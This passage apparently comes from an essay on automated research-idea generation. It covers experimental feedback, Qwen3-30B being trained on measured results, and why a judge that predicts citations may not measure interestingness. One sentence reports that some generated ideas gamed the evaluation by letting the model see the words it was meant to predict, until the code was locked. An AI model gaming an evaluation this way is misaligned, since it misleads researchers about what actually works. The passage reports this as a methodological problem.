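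An experiment can also give an idea the wrong score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% ran and produced a result, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. A system that treats a failed run as a bad idea would have rejected many ideas because of which model wrote the code. During development, some ideas gained an unfair advantage by giving the small language model access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to lock the evaluation code to prevent this.

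Training gave less encouraging results than the search. When the researchers used the measured result as a reward to train Qwen3-30B, the average idea improved but the best idea did not. The model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became shorter. Code for simple ideas rarely crashes, so these ideas are a safe way to earn a reward. The score measured performance correctly, but maximising its average did not produce the exceptional ideas that research needs.

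Experimental feedback also works best where somebody has already decided what counts as better. The winning idea for the mathematics problem was to remove two standard components from the training algorithm and then tune the settings carefully. That was useful to anyone who wanted higher accuracy on that test, but the 69.4% accuracy doesn't show whether other researchers would learn anything from the idea.

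### From an outcome to interestingness

A judge that predicts citations has passed a fair test as a citation predictor, just as the reward model trained by Bao and colleagues has passed one as a predictor of scientists' novelty ratings. To call the judge's score a measure of interestingness, researchers also have to show that interesting ideas get more citations, and that the judge predicts citations because its scores track interestingness rather than something else that affects citations.

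The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that a score correlates with citations at $a$, and citations correlate with interestingness at $b$. The correlation between the score and interestingness can then lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a = 0.65$ and $b = 0.5$, the correlation between the score and interestingness can be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.98. The score could be an excellent measure of interestingness, or it could predict citations entirely from fashionable topics and slightly favour dull ideas. The correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if $a^2 + b^2$ exceeds 1, which requires $b$ to be above 0.76 when $a = 0.65$.

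Researchers could estimate $b$ by asking a defined group, such as specialists in one field, to rate how interesting they find anonymous ideas from papers with known citation counts. They would have to exclude papers that the specialists recognise. If they also computed the judge's scores for the same ideas, they could measure the correlation between those scores and the specialists' ratings directly, without relying on the range.

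The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where using a theorem in a later proof is much like citing a paper. In Gangloff's data, later use was a poor guide to which theorems mathematicians single out. If citations are an equally weak guide to what scientists find interesting, a score that predicted citations perfectly would still be a poor measure of interestingness.
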